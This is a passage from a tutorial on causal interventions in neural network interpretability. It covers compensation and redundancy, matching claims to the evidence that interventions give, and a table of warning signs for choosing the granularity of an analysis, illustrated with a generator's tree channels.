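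Redundant channels carry the signal before the analyst intervenes. In compensation, other parts of the network change their activity in response. Suppose B is in a later layer than A:

- B := max(0, 5 − A)
- Y := A + B

When A is 4, B is 1 and Y is 5. Setting A to 0 raises B to 5, so Y stays at 5 and the total effect of A is 0. If the analyst also holds B at its original value of 1, Y drops to 1, so the effect of A without compensation is 4. An analyst who plans to delete A needs the total effect, while one who wants to know what A normally contributes needs the effect without compensation.

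Channels in the same layer of a feed-forward network can't compensate for each other in this way, since none of them receives the others' outputs. Any compensation has to come from later layers. Hu and colleagues report that in language models, later components partly make up for a removed attention head, by an amount that varies between inputs. Such compensation makes false negatives likely at fine granularity, because a small change is often easier to make up for than the loss of a whole group.

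Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that shows how to test whether one group of variables can compensate for another. Neurons in both halves of the brain keep track of a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the movement. The two sides could restore each other, which silencing only one side could not show. In a generator, the analyst can zero a group in one layer and a group in the next separately, then zero both together.

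Interventions can also make a part look more important than it is. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the bird from singing, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden change disrupts other regions that can function without the silenced one. Zeroing channels in a trained generator is also a sudden change. If the generator could draw trees again after a little more training, the channels were important to the trained network but not essential to the task.

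### Matching the claim to the intervention

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims in interpretability go further than the evidence. It asks researchers to state what quantity they want to know, which interventions would measure it, and which other explanations those interventions can't rule out. Its main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. Predicting refusals from a layer's activations shows only that the layer contains the information. Causing refusals by changing the activations shows an effect under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that it will work against new attacks.

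The same distinctions apply to the tree group:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The group is active in pictures with trees | An analyst can predict trees from the group | Whether the group affects the trees |
| Zeroing the group removes trees from most of 1,000 churches | Zeroing reduces trees in this kind of image | Whether another group could do the same |
| Zeroing the group removes the tree from one particular church | That tree depended on the group's normal values | Whether this is true of other churches |

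The claim also has to be about the variable the analyst changed. Zeroing 32 complete maps tests the group, not any one channel or position in it. Two groups that both remove trees when zeroed may still behave differently when the analyst copies in maps from another picture. Joshi and colleagues compare this kind of limit to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

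Hu and colleagues add that showing a component matters doesn't establish what it does. The tree group might draw leaves, or it might mark where vegetation should go, with later layers drawing it. If it marks positions, shifting its maps to the left should move the trees without changing their appearance. If it also sets the texture, copying in its maps from a picture of bare trees should remove the leaves.

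### Warning signs

Several problems can produce the same warning sign, so the causes in this table are first guesses to test.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next granularity to try |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing single channels does almost nothing, but zeroing many together has a large effect | Redundancy | Groups of channels or a shared direction |
| Copying the rest of the layer also changes the object | The group is incomplete | A larger group |
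| A whole group has no effect, although its activity predicts the object | Later layers compensate, or the information takes another route | Groups in two successive layers, as separate variables |
| The group does no better than random sets of the same size | The group contains mostly irrelevant channels | Smaller groups or single channels |
| Changing one group alters two unrelated things | The group is too coarse | Smaller groups, or directions if a single channel does the same |
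| The same coarse value has different effects | The summary leaves out something that later layers use | Complete activation maps |
| A channel's effect differs between the border and the centre | Padding | Regions of the map |
| Many channels change groups when the images change | There are too many groups, or channels belong to several | Fewer, larger groups or directions |
| Copying a group gives broken pictures | Its values depend on channels outside the group | The group merged with those channels |
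| A learned map scores well but fails on new kinds of input | The map is too flexible | Whole channels or linear directions |
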